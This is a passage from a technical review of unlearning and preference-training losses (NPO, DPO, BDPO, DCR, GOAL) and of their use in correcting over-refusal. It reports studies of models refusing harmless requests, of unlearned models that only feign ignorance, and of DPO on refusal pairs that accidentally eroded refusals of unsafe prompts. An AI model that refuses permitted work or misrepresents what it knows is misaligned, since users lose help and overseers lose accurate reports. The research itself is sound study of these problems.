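Unlearning has no preferred reply, so they drop the first term. With p for the current probability of the unwanted text, p_ref for its probability under the frozen starting model, and a scaling factor of 2/β, this leaves

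L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p / p_ref)) = (2/β) log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

The loss approaches zero as p does, so it has a floor. To find the gradient, let R = log(p / p_ref), so that the loss is (2/β) log(1 + e^(βR)). Its slope with respect to R is 2e^(βR) / (1 + e^(βR)). Since p_ref is a constant, the gradient of R is the gradient of log p, and therefore

∇L_NPO = W ∇log p, where W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

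Plain unlikelihood has the gradient ∇log p, which amounts to W = 1 throughout. NPO starts at the same strength, because p equals p_ref before training, and weakens as the text becomes rarer than it was under the reference model:

| Probability of the text, relative to the reference model | W, β = 0.1 | W, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
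| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

As β approaches 0, both p^β and p_ref^β approach 1, so W approaches 1 and NPO becomes plain unlikelihood. For small β, the loss is approximately (2/β) log 2 + log p − log p_ref, which is plain unlikelihood plus a constant.

For a single text, NPO changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, much like bounded unlikelihood for a single token. Over a whole forget set, the direction can change too, because texts the model has already forgotten get less weight. Unlike the weight in a pairwise loss, NPO's weight shrinks once the model gives the text a much lower probability than it used to, regardless of what the model now writes instead.

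### How fast each loss moves the model

Zhang and colleagues prove a result about speed for a much simpler model, a logistic classifier with two classes. They make the following assumptions:

- There are no more forget examples than input features, and the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent.
- Any two of these vectors are nearly at right angles, and the more examples there are, the closer to a right angle they must be.
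- The lengths of the vectors and the size of the starting weights lie within fixed bounds.
- For NPO, the step size is at most 1.

Under these assumptions, the distance from the starting model after t steps grows in proportion to t with plain unlikelihood but only like log t with NPO, so NPO slows the drift a great deal without stopping it. Suppose plain unlikelihood lowers a text's log-probability by 1 at every step. If each step is multiplied by W, with β = 0.1, the total drop is about 29 after 100 steps, 53 after 1,000 and 76 after 10,000.

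The theorem measures distance by how far the logits move on the forget examples, so it doesn't bound the damage to other text. It also covers only two classes, which are too few to separate a sensible alternative from nonsense. The evidence that NPO keeps text readable therefore has to come from experiments.

### How well NPO works

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, only methods based on NPO reached meaningful forget quality in the 5% task. In the 10% task, only NPO combined with a *retain loss* (ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set) reached it while largely preserving utility. With a larger weight on the retain loss, this combination could make the model forget 50% or 90% of the authors and keep utility above 0.55. The model gave fluent but wrong answers about forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions.

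Later results suggest that the retain loss does much of this work. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* gives figures for the 5% task, again after ten passes:

| Training loss | Utility, Llama-2-7B | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility, Llama-3.2-3B | Forget quality, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.76 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Plain unlikelihood | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
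| Plain unlikelihood and retain loss | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| NPO and retain loss | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Without a retain loss, NPO forgot well but lost most or all of the model's utility. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) tested it on MUSE-News, a benchmark for forgetting news articles. The original model scored 55.2 on questions about the articles it should remember, and NPO alone and plain unlikelihood each reduced this to 0.0. The paper's own variant of plain unlikelihood also scored 0 at all seven settings tested. NPO with a retain loss scored 40.5.

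However, that last model had not forgotten much. Its score for reproducing the unwanted articles word for word fell from 58.4 to 1.2, but on questions about their content it still scored 54.6, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for a model that never trained on them.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached about 2 and then declined. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. If so, fluency comes mostly from the retain loss, which trains on good text, and NPO's fading weight helps by interfering less with it.

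### Suppressing only the unwanted words

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* argues, like *Unlearning What Matters*, that only some words of an unwanted answer need to be suppressed. It attributes the damage from methods such as NPO to their suppressing the other words too. It proposes having ChatGPT mark the words that carry the unwanted fact, such as a place of birth, and applying the loss only to those words.

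Applying the loss only to unwanted words gave mixed results. On Llama-2-7B in the 5% task, it raised utility from 0.00 to 0.57 for plain unlikelihood, but forget quality was only 0.01, so the model had kept its abilities without forgetting properly. For NPO, utility rose from 0.11 to 0.21 with no loss of forget quality. On Llama-3.2-3B, utility was no higher than 0.02 with either loss. Even with this restriction, the model also became worse at predicting the general words in the same answers, presumably because predicting both kinds of words depends on the same weights.

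The paper therefore adds cross-entropy on the general words and replaces NPO with a loss on the unwanted words' raw logits. The full method reached a utility of 0.67 and a forget quality of 0.96 on Llama-2-7B. Using logits removes one cause of squeezing, since this loss cannot fall just because other logits rise. If the logits can move independently, lowering an unwanted word's logit makes every other token gain probability in proportion to what it already had.

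When a loss suppresses a refusal, squeezing probability toward the runner-up can protect fluency if the runner-up is a good answer, so proportional gains are not always better. In the earlier four-token example, lowering only the logit of "Sorry" until its probability is 0.01 raises the other tokens proportionally, which leaves "Sure" at 0.59, "Here" at 0.30 and the stray token at 0.10. Under plain unlikelihood with free logits, which squeezes, the stray token never exceeded 0.03.

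### What the unlearned model still reveals

NPO can also suppress a sentence without removing its meaning. In an example from Li and colleagues, the original model answered that an author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the probability of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." Replies to which the original model assigned high probability tended to have the same meaning as the target answer, and the model kept assigning them probability throughout NPO training.

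Their remedy is to suppress the model's own likely replies along with the original target. One version samples complete replies and adds them to the forget set. When Li and colleagues used this version to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model scored 0.54 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 0.44 after NPO and 0.58 before unlearning. Forgetting was also slightly better than with NPO.

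The fading weight can also make forgetting stop too early. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 unlearning methods on three model sizes. They measured how strongly each model still favoured the right token over its closest competitor at the most uncertain position in each answer. In 41 of 42 cases, the preference remained stronger than in a model trained without the forget set. The exception was a method based on plain unlikelihood, which had destroyed the model's general ability. They explain that, with losses like NPO, the push against a token weakens as the token becomes less likely, while the retain loss keeps pulling the other way, so forgetting stops early and further training does not help.

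A model that replies "I don't know" has not necessarily forgotten the answer. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, evaluated nine methods and found that a model fine-tuned to give this reply often refused open questions but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. They also report that such training tends to link the phrase to particular wordings, so the model often doesn't refuse when someone rephrases the question. To test whether refusals last, they ask again and count only the questions that the model refuses both times. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, point out that distinctive refusals can reveal which subjects a developer removed.

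Some models that appeared to admit ignorance were only selecting a position on the list of answers. Gu and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions, and models trained with plain unlikelihood or its variants chose it often, despite having lost much of their general ability. The models still chose it when the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, but the rate dropped toward chance when the researchers shuffled the options. Gu and colleagues also show NPO producing repetitive tokens in reply to an open question, so its fading weight does not guarantee readable text.

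### Do these results apply to refusals?

None of these experiments suppressed a refusal, and refusals differ from typical unlearning targets in important ways. They are short and formulaic, they use common words, and the model usually has a fluent alternative. The last difference is smaller than it looks, because a model that must forget an author's birthplace also has fluent alternatives, such as another city, and plain unlikelihood still led to collapse. The alternative helps mainly at the start of training. A trainer repairing a mistaken refusal has a better chance of stopping in time, because training can end as soon as the model reliably gives the answer, while unlearning has to continue until the model resembles one that never saw the data.

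Length affects NPO in particular. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that NPO's update depends on the text's score under the reference model and can therefore vary with length. Suppose training cuts the probability of every token in an unwanted text by 20%. The total log-probability of a 100-token text falls by 22.3, and with β = 0.1 the weight on its update drops to 0.19. For a five-token refusal, the total falls by only 1.1 and the weight is still 0.94. The refusal would need β = 2 for its weight to drop to 0.19 after the same 20% cut. With the common setting of 0.1, NPO would still be lowering the refusal's probability at about two-thirds strength after the refusal had become a thousand times rarer, which is hardly different from plain unlikelihood.

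Refusals are also repetitive across examples. A model may give almost the same refusal to 200 different questions, whereas a forget set may contain 200 different answers. Each refusal example then lowers the probability of the same few tokens in similar contexts, and the effects add up. This conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the examples barely overlap. With so much overlap, refusals probably disappear in fewer steps, and a step size suited to unlearning is probably too large.

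Choosing which words to suppress is harder when all of them are common. For long texts, *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* masks each word in turn and treats it as general, and so not to be suppressed, if a small language model can predict it. In "I cannot help with that", the small model might predict every word, which would leave nothing to suppress. The remaining option is the earlier one of choosing words by position and concentrating on the opening.

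A loss that increases uncertainty is also a poor fit. The loss in *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability, and stops when the entropy reaches a set share of its maximum, where the gradient becomes exactly zero. If that share were one half and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, the model would be as uncertain at that point as if it were choosing among 179 equally likely tokens. That may be acceptable where a model should have forgotten a name, but not at the start of an answer about Python processes.

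The shift to paraphrases is the result most likely to carry over to refusals, since a model can easily reword one. Li and colleagues' remedy would also apply, but some of the likely replies sampled from a model that refuses by mistake may be good answers, and the trainer would have to remove those before suppressing the rest.

Supplying a preferred reply brings a different risk, which is that the model may overuse it. Zhang and colleagues also tested DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred reply and the forgotten answer as the rejected one. The models tended to say "I don't know" to common-sense questions too. If a trainer uses one stock opening, such as "Sure, here is how to do that", as the affirmative reply for every prompt, the model could likewise start using it on unrelated prompts.

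## Evidence from preference training, where there are pairs

Developers use preference training to make a chat model favour better replies. Each training example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one, so the loss includes a text to favour, which plain unlikelihood and NPO lack. The preferred reply still may not become more likely, because DPO and its relatives reward a wider margin between the two, and the margin also widens when both replies lose probability and the rejected one loses more.

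### Both replies can lose probability

Cho and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies while training Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked replies to general requests. Under DPO both fell, and the rejected reply's fell more steeply. The combined probability of the two replies also fell, so they conclude that DPO moves probability to texts outside the training data. The run exaggerates normal training, since it made 100 passes over 1% of the data and used a step size 50 to 100 times as large as in their main experiments.

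The falling total doesn't show what the model writes instead. Many of these replies are hundreds of tokens long, so the two replies in a pair together had almost no probability even before training. The lost probability could have gone to paraphrases or nonsense. It probably did not go to unrelated replies, since those lost even more log-probability than the preferred ones in the Pythia-410M experiment described earlier. This fits the squeezing effect.

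*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* also plots the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies during DPO. In discussing DPO, it gives two samples of degenerate text and notes that such output is usually nonsense. Including a preferred reply in the loss therefore doesn't rule out garbled text.

### From "No" to "Yes"

One-word replies make it possible to see exactly where the probability goes. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) asked three models to say in a single token whether they agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts per setting. Earlier researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, long replies or having many training examples, and this design rules out the last two explanations.

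The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
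| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the replies that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the tokens that gained probability were mostly other spellings of the preferred word, such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a space before it, which the model treats as separate tokens. When the two had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer, so a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" could start to say "Yes".

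The appendix shows when this happened. The next table gives each token's average gain in probability since the start of DPO, for OLMo-1B trained to prefer "Yes" to "No".

| Token | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.87 | +0.42 | +0.18 |
| "Yes" with a space before it | +0.04 | +0.41 | +0.60 |
| "yes" with a space before it | +0.003 | +0.08 | +0.13 |

The probability of the preferred token rose sharply in the first few steps and began to fall later. It was still higher at step 100 than at the start, so the drop to 0.27 in the first table is apparently from a peak during training.

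The shift to the opposite answer could also be temporary. In OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5 in all eight of the runs that Razin and colleagues kept (they discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step). By step 25, the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a space before it, and "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers. This complicates the earlier advice to stop training early, because stopping at step 5 would have left the model at its worst, even though the loss had fallen at every step.

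IPO, which targets a finite margin, helped in some cases. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell less than under DPO, from 0.99 to 0.95. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, as bad as under DPO, and "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25. Skipping the initial fine-tuning also gave mixed results. For OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85 when trained against "Never". For Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to nearly zero when trained against "Yes", though it shifted to harmless variants such as "certain".

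### Why similar replies cause displacement

Razin and colleagues attribute the failure to how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the context into a vector h, the *hidden embedding*. Each token v has a vector W_v, the *token unembedding*, and its logit is the inner product W_v · h. Changing h therefore changes all the logits at once. If each logit could move independently, the pairwise loss would always make the preferred token more likely.

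Consider only the part of a training step that changes h. The margin between the preferred token c and the rejected token r is (W_c − W_r) · h, so the step moves h in the direction W_c − W_r. The logit of any token v then changes in proportion to

W_v · (W_c − W_r)

A third token gains more than the preferred one if its vector lines up better with this difference. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, where the first is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1). With "No" preferred to "Never", the difference is (1, 1). Because "Never" is the stronger negative, moving away from it means moving toward agreement. A step of size 2 gives:

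| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never (rejected) | −4 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Yes | +4 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The margin has grown by 4, as the loss wanted, but the model now mostly says "Yes".

If the trainer rejects "Yes" instead, the difference is (−2, 0), and a step of size 1 also widens the margin by 4. "No" falls to 0.53, but the probability it loses moves to "Never", and "Yes" drops to 0.0006. The preferred token, "No", loses probability in both cases, but in the second the model's answer is still negative.

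For single tokens, Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the more similar its vector is to the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two vectors. They also measured this difference in the trained models. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, its component along the "No" vector had a length of 0.16 and its perpendicular component had a length of 3.14, so nearly all of the push went in directions unrelated to "No". The perpendicular component was larger for all six pairs in the first table.

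The proof assumes that every hidden embedding can be adjusted freely, and it describes the change at one instant. In a real network, the embeddings of different contexts depend on the same weights, so the theory needs experimental support for longer replies.

### A score for finding the harmful pairs

For replies of several tokens, the hidden embeddings matter too. If the model is in nearly the same internal state while writing the two replies, lowering the rejected one also lowers the preferred one. Razin and colleagues turn this into the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred reply, and H_r the same sum for the rejected reply. Then

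CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

A higher score means the two replies are more similar and, according to the theory, that the preferred reply's probability will fall further during training. The exact theorem multiplies each pair of embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Those coefficients were mostly positive in practice, and the score sets them all to 1. Computing the score takes one pass of the network over the data, before any training.

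They tested the score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained models with DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement. Training on high-scoring pairs made the preferred replies much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely.

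Two simpler measures failed to isolate the harmful pairs in the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one reply into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign. The other compared only the replies' final hidden embeddings. With either measure, the preferred replies gained probability in almost every group.

The lengths of the replies affect the score. In current models, the hidden embeddings of different replies usually point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of their inner products were positive. A long rejected reply therefore adds many positive terms to H_c · H_r, and pairs with high scores often had a rejected reply longer than the preferred one. In one such pair, the preferred reply had 255 tokens and the rejected one had 786. By this measure, preferring a full answer to a short refusal is fairly safe,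 but preferring a one-word "Sure" to a 60-token refusal is risky. Razin and colleagues also define a version that uses average embeddings instead of sums, to avoid selecting data by length.

### Pairs of refusals that made models comply

Displacement matters most here when the preferred reply is a refusal. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe prompts more reliably. They used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and built the training data in four steps:

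1. Sample two replies to each prompt from the model itself.
2. Label each reply as a refusal or not with a judge model.
3. Prefer the refusal if only one of the two replies refuses.
4. If both refuse, or neither does, let a separate reward model choose.

Both models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO then trained each model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops.

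The researchers had in effect suppressed refusals by accident, even though their loss treated a refusal as the preferred text in most pairs. In the examples they print, models that had refused twice before training wrote fluent, compliant replies afterward, so refusals can be suppressed without the model writing nonsense. However, the researchers measured refusals with a judge and did not score fluency across the whole set.

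Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant replies both had higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either high-scoring kind alone also reduced refusals. This may seem odd for pairs of two compliant replies, since refusals could have absorbed some of the probability those replies lost. The drop shows that the outcome of training is hard to predict from the label of the rejected reply.

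Razin and colleagues then compared three remedies:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. The refusal rate no longer dropped, and it rose more than with an anchor.
- **An anchor.** Adding cross-entropy on the preferred replies to the DPO loss also prevented the drop.
- **Other data.** They used replies from a range of models, labelled by people, instead of the model's own. With these pairs the preferred replies gained probability.

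Keeping up to 15% of the pairs when filtering worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Filtering this strictly requires a large initial pool of pairs. The preferred replies still lost log-probability after filtering, even though the models refused more. A single refusal can lose probability while refusals as a group gain it, so a fall in the preferred reply's probability is not always a failure.

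In most preference training, displacement seems benign. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved instruction following and benchmark scores, and they don't claim that displacement is always catastrophic.

### An answer that opens like the refusal

Someone correcting mistaken refusals will normally pair a refusal with an answer, and pairs of that kind scored low. The risk returns if the trainer writes the answer by lightly editing the refusal. "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that" differ in one word, and the model is in a similar state while writing most of both.

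A simplified calculation shows how this changes the CHES score. Suppose every hidden embedding has length 1 and embeddings of different contexts are at right angles, except where stated. Two five-token replies share the first context, which is the prompt, so an answer worded completely differently from the refusal scores 1 − 5 = −4. "I can help with that" also shares the context after "I". If each of its three later embeddings has an inner product of 0.9 with its counterpart in the refusal, the score is 2 + 2.7 − 5 = −0.3, close to the zero that two identical replies would score.

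The pushes on the shared opening cancel, as derived earlier, so any damage comes after the replies diverge. Suppose the model gives "help" a probability of 0.9 after "I can" and 0.5 after "I cannot". If we ignore their common weight, the loss pushes the logit of "help" up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.5 in the second. With an overlap of 0.9, the net push after "I can" is 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35, so the wanted answer becomes less likely. With an overlap of 0.1, the net push is 0.1 − 0.05 = +0.05. In this example, the wanted answer becomes more likely only if the overlap is below 0.2.

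For the Python question, "Use the kill command" is therefore a better preferred reply than an edited refusal. But shared words are only a rough sign of displacement, since edit distance did not predict it in the tests on UltraFeedback. The score is a better check because it uses the model's own embeddings. Razin and colleagues did not test refusals against edited refusals, so the conclusion about them rests on theory.

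Stock refusals create a related conflict between prompts. Razin and colleagues show that displacement gets worse when the preferred reply to one prompt is the rejected reply to another. A trainer who wants to fix over-refusal without losing safety will create such pairs by rejecting "I cannot help with that" for the Python question and preferring it for a harmful request. The model can satisfy both pairs only by learning to tell the prompts apart. Until it does, training against the refusal on harmless prompts also makes it less likely on harmful ones.

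### Bounding the push on the rejected reply

Filtering changes the data, while most other repairs change how the loss treats one of the two replies. For example, Cho and colleagues' bounded DPO (BDPO), described earlier, mixes the rejected reply's current and starting probabilities.

The effect is easiest to see in the gradient. Let λ be the weight of the current model in the mixture. Besides the usual DPO weight, the push on the rejected reply's log-probability then has the multiplier

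λ p_r / (λ p_r + (1 − λ) p_ref,r)

At λ = 0.5, the recommended setting, the rejected reply's multiplier is p_r / (p_r + p_ref,r), which is half of NPO's weight at β = 1. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when the reply has become ten times rarer, and to 0.001 when it has become a thousand times rarer. The preferred reply keeps a multiplier of 1 throughout. BDPO therefore suppresses the rejected reply less as it becomes rarer, but keeps reinforcing the preferred one until the margin is large.

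Cho and colleagues compared it with DPO plus an anchor and with DPOP, an earlier repair that adds a penalty only while the preferred reply is less likely than it was at the start. At the usual setting, the penalty multiplies the part of the gradient that raises that reply's probability by 6. The table shows scores on IFEval, a 541-item test of instruction following, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows how far each model had moved from its reference model, measured as KL divergence, after the exaggerated run of 100 passes.

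| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model | KL divergence, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 | 372 |
| DPO with anchor | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 | 347 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 | 240 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 | 177 |

BDPO came first in every column, but the differences on the benchmarks are small. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported each method's best combination of step size and training length, so chance could explain some of the gaps. Ordinary DPO also raised the smaller model's IFEval score, from 23.03 after fine-tuning on the preferred replies to 25.25. This supports the view that displacement often does little visible harm.

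These benchmarks don't measure fluency directly. A model that writes nonsense would score badly on both, but a model could lose some fluency and still score well. The only direct evidence is one sample per method from the 100-pass run, in reply to a request to solve X² + 3 = 12. The DPO model repeated the same equation over and over, but the reference model did too before preference training, so DPO may not be the cause. The model with the anchor wrote a long string of unrelated fractions with denominator 15. The DPOP model gave a readable but wrong answer, and the BDPO model gave the right one after a muddled intermediate step.

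The model produced this string of fractions even though, during the same run, the anchor drove the probability of the preferred replies in the training data toward 1. An anchor only keeps the texts it trains on probable, and with enough repetition it can make the model memorise them at the expense of everything else. SafeMLLM's anchor kept refusals readable on its own training questions, which is an easier test.

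### Other places to intervene

*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push on a rejected reply that is already rare, which is the case where the squeezing effect is most extreme. BDPO's multiplier instead depends on how far a reply's probability has fallen since training began, so a reply that starts at one in a million still gets a multiplier of 0.5 at the first step. A gate based on rarity would weaken that push immediately, which should help when the rejected refusals come from another model and the trained model would never have written them.

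Another loss, SLIME, combines an anchor with a floor on token probabilities. A floor on single tokens gives the trainer more control than a bound on a whole reply. If no token in "I cannot help with that" may fall below a probability of 0.01, the sentence's log-probability cannot fall below about −23. Training also can't keep lowering the probability of "with" after "help" to improve the loss. But the same floor would leave the opening "I" with at least a 1% chance, so the trainer has to choose between a low refusal rate and strong protection for common words.

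*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* also examines individual tokens, in a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, which compares several sampled answers to the same question. The thesis finds a milder effect there, related to likelihood displacement. It reduces the penalty on those tokens in wrong answers whose suppression would hurt the right answers. This improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models. The scores measure correct answers, so any effect on fluency is again an inference.

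Zhao and colleagues' dual-objective safety training goes further by using separate objectives to teach the model to refuse and to make it unlearn harmful text. DPO controls both with one weight. Suppose that under DPO the rejected reply's log-probability falls by 60 and the preferred reply's by 10. The margin grows by 50, so with β = 0.1 the sigmoid part of the weight drops to 0.007 and training nearly stops, although the preferred reply is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. With separate objectives, the loss on the preferred reply does not fade when the rejected reply becomes very unlikely.

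The same separation could work in reverse for a mistaken refusal. The trainer would use cross-entropy on a good answer to the Python question and a bounded loss on the refusal, with separate weights and stopping points. Because the answer's loss no longer depends on the refusal's, the trainer could turn off the refusal loss once the model stopped refusing and keep training on answers if they were still poor.

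## Evidence from work on mistaken refusals

Researchers who try to fix over-refusal want to reduce refusals of harmless requests only. Most of them change how the model represents prompts, what the refusals in its training data look like, or how it picks tokens while writing, rather than using a loss that lowers the probability of refusals. Their results show how much a trainer can achieve without such a loss.

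### How safety training moves the margin of harmless prompts

A model can learn to refuse the Python question even if the question never appears in its training data. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* explains this with the margin of a good answer over a refusal. (The paper subtracts the other way round.) Let g_a be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the answer to the Python question, and g_r the gradient of the same loss on a refusal. Let h be the average gradient from harmful prompts paired with refusals. A safety-training step of size η changes the weights by −ηh, so for small steps the margin changes by

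Δm = −η (g_r · h − g_a · h)

The dot product of two examples' gradients measures how much a training step on one also trains the model on the other. The margin therefore falls if the gradient for refusing harmful requests has a larger dot product with the gradient for refusing the Python question than with the gradient for answering it. If these dot products are 0.6 and 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, each step lowers the margin by 0.004. If the gradients stayed the same for 1,000 steps, a margin of 3 would fall to −1, and the chance that the model gives the answer rather than the refusal would drop from 95% to 27%.

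Measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat support this account. The gradients from harmful prompts were very similar to one another and lay mostly along a few directions, so their effects added up. They were also more similar to the refusal gradients of harmless-looking prompts than to the answer gradients. The paper connects the concentration along a few directions to how repetitive refusals are. Its formal result holds only if the effect along those directions outweighs the effect in all others.

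Lu and colleagues describe the same spillover in terms of similarity between prompts. The similarity between harmful and harmless-looking prompts was high and stayed roughly constant throughout safety training, so ordinary fine-tuning on refusals evidently does little to teach a model to distinguish them.

### Contrasting prompts instead of replies

Lu and colleagues' remedy is DCR (discernment via contrastive refinement), an extra stage before safety training. DCR compares the model's internal features for two prompts, whereas a pairwise loss compares two replies to one prompt. DCR requires no refusal sentence, so the model cannot lower its loss by rewording a refusal or making one word improbable.

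The stage works on activations at a middle layer, with all later layers frozen. If a harmful prompt and a harmless-looking one have a cosine similarity above 0.25, the loss pushes them apart. If two prompts of the same kind have a similarity below 0.75, it pulls them together. Pairs that meet these targets get no weight, so the loss has a stopping point, much as IPO does. Lu and colleagues used 250 harmless-looking prompts and 500 harmful ones, and the stage took under a minute. They then ran standard safety fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals.

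The table compares this with the same fine-tuning alone. All figures are percentages. The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's replies to those of the model with standard training, so that model scores 50 by definition.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 72 | 75 | 72 | 50.0 |
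| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DCR first | 83 | 86 | 81 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34 | 87 | 95 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DCR first | 71 | 94 | 94 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 59 | 89 | 93 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | DCR first | 85 | 92 | 91 | 46.0 |

Refusals of harmless prompts fell sharply with little loss of safety, but the two larger models wrote somewhat worse replies. On the small model, extending the stage from three passes over the data to five lowered the win rate from 51.8 to 44.3. The paper's additional experiments give 93 instead of 83 for the small Qwen model on OR-Bench. Scores on the XSTest benchmark were higher still, at 93–98%, but DCR was trained on its harmless-looking prompts.

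Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that reducing the similarity at the middle layer limits the spillover, but one step is invalid. It shows that the feature similarity and the product of two gradient sizes have the same upper bound, then concludes that the product is at most the similarity. The case for DCR therefore depends on the experiments, in which the spillover measure fell.

*Revisiting Over-refusal* retrained DCR on three chat models that had already had safety training, and found much smaller gains. The paper's own method, GOAL, also separates the features of the two kinds of prompts, and it removes any component of the harmless-looking examples' gradients that lies along the ten main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. The table gives the average percentage of harmless-looking prompts answered on five benchmarks, and the percentage of safe replies on JailbreakBench,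 a set of harmful requests.

| Training | Answered, Gemma-7B | Answered, Llama-2-7B | Answered, Llama-2-13B | Safe, Gemma-7B | Safe, Llama-2-7B | Safe, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72 | 62 | 60 | 90 | 96 | 96 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76 | 85 | 84 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| DCR | 77 | 86 | 81 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| GOAL | 86 | 91 | 90 | 97 | 96 | 97 |

DCR may suit base models better than chat models, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. The row for ordinary fine-tuning matters more here. That method uses plain cross-entropy on 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers, and 100 harmless-looking prompts with answers. No part of that loss penalizes refusals, yet on the two Llama models it produced most of GOAL's improvement. Results also improved on benchmarks that supplied no training prompts.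 On OKTest, for example, Llama-2-7B went from answering 76% of the prompts to 92%.

Lu and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. After they added the 250 XSTest prompts to their fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B answered 53% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 34%, but the other two models did not improve. Harmless-looking prompts made up about 1% of that data, compared with 20% in the later experiment, which could explain the difference.

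### Pairs of answers and refusals

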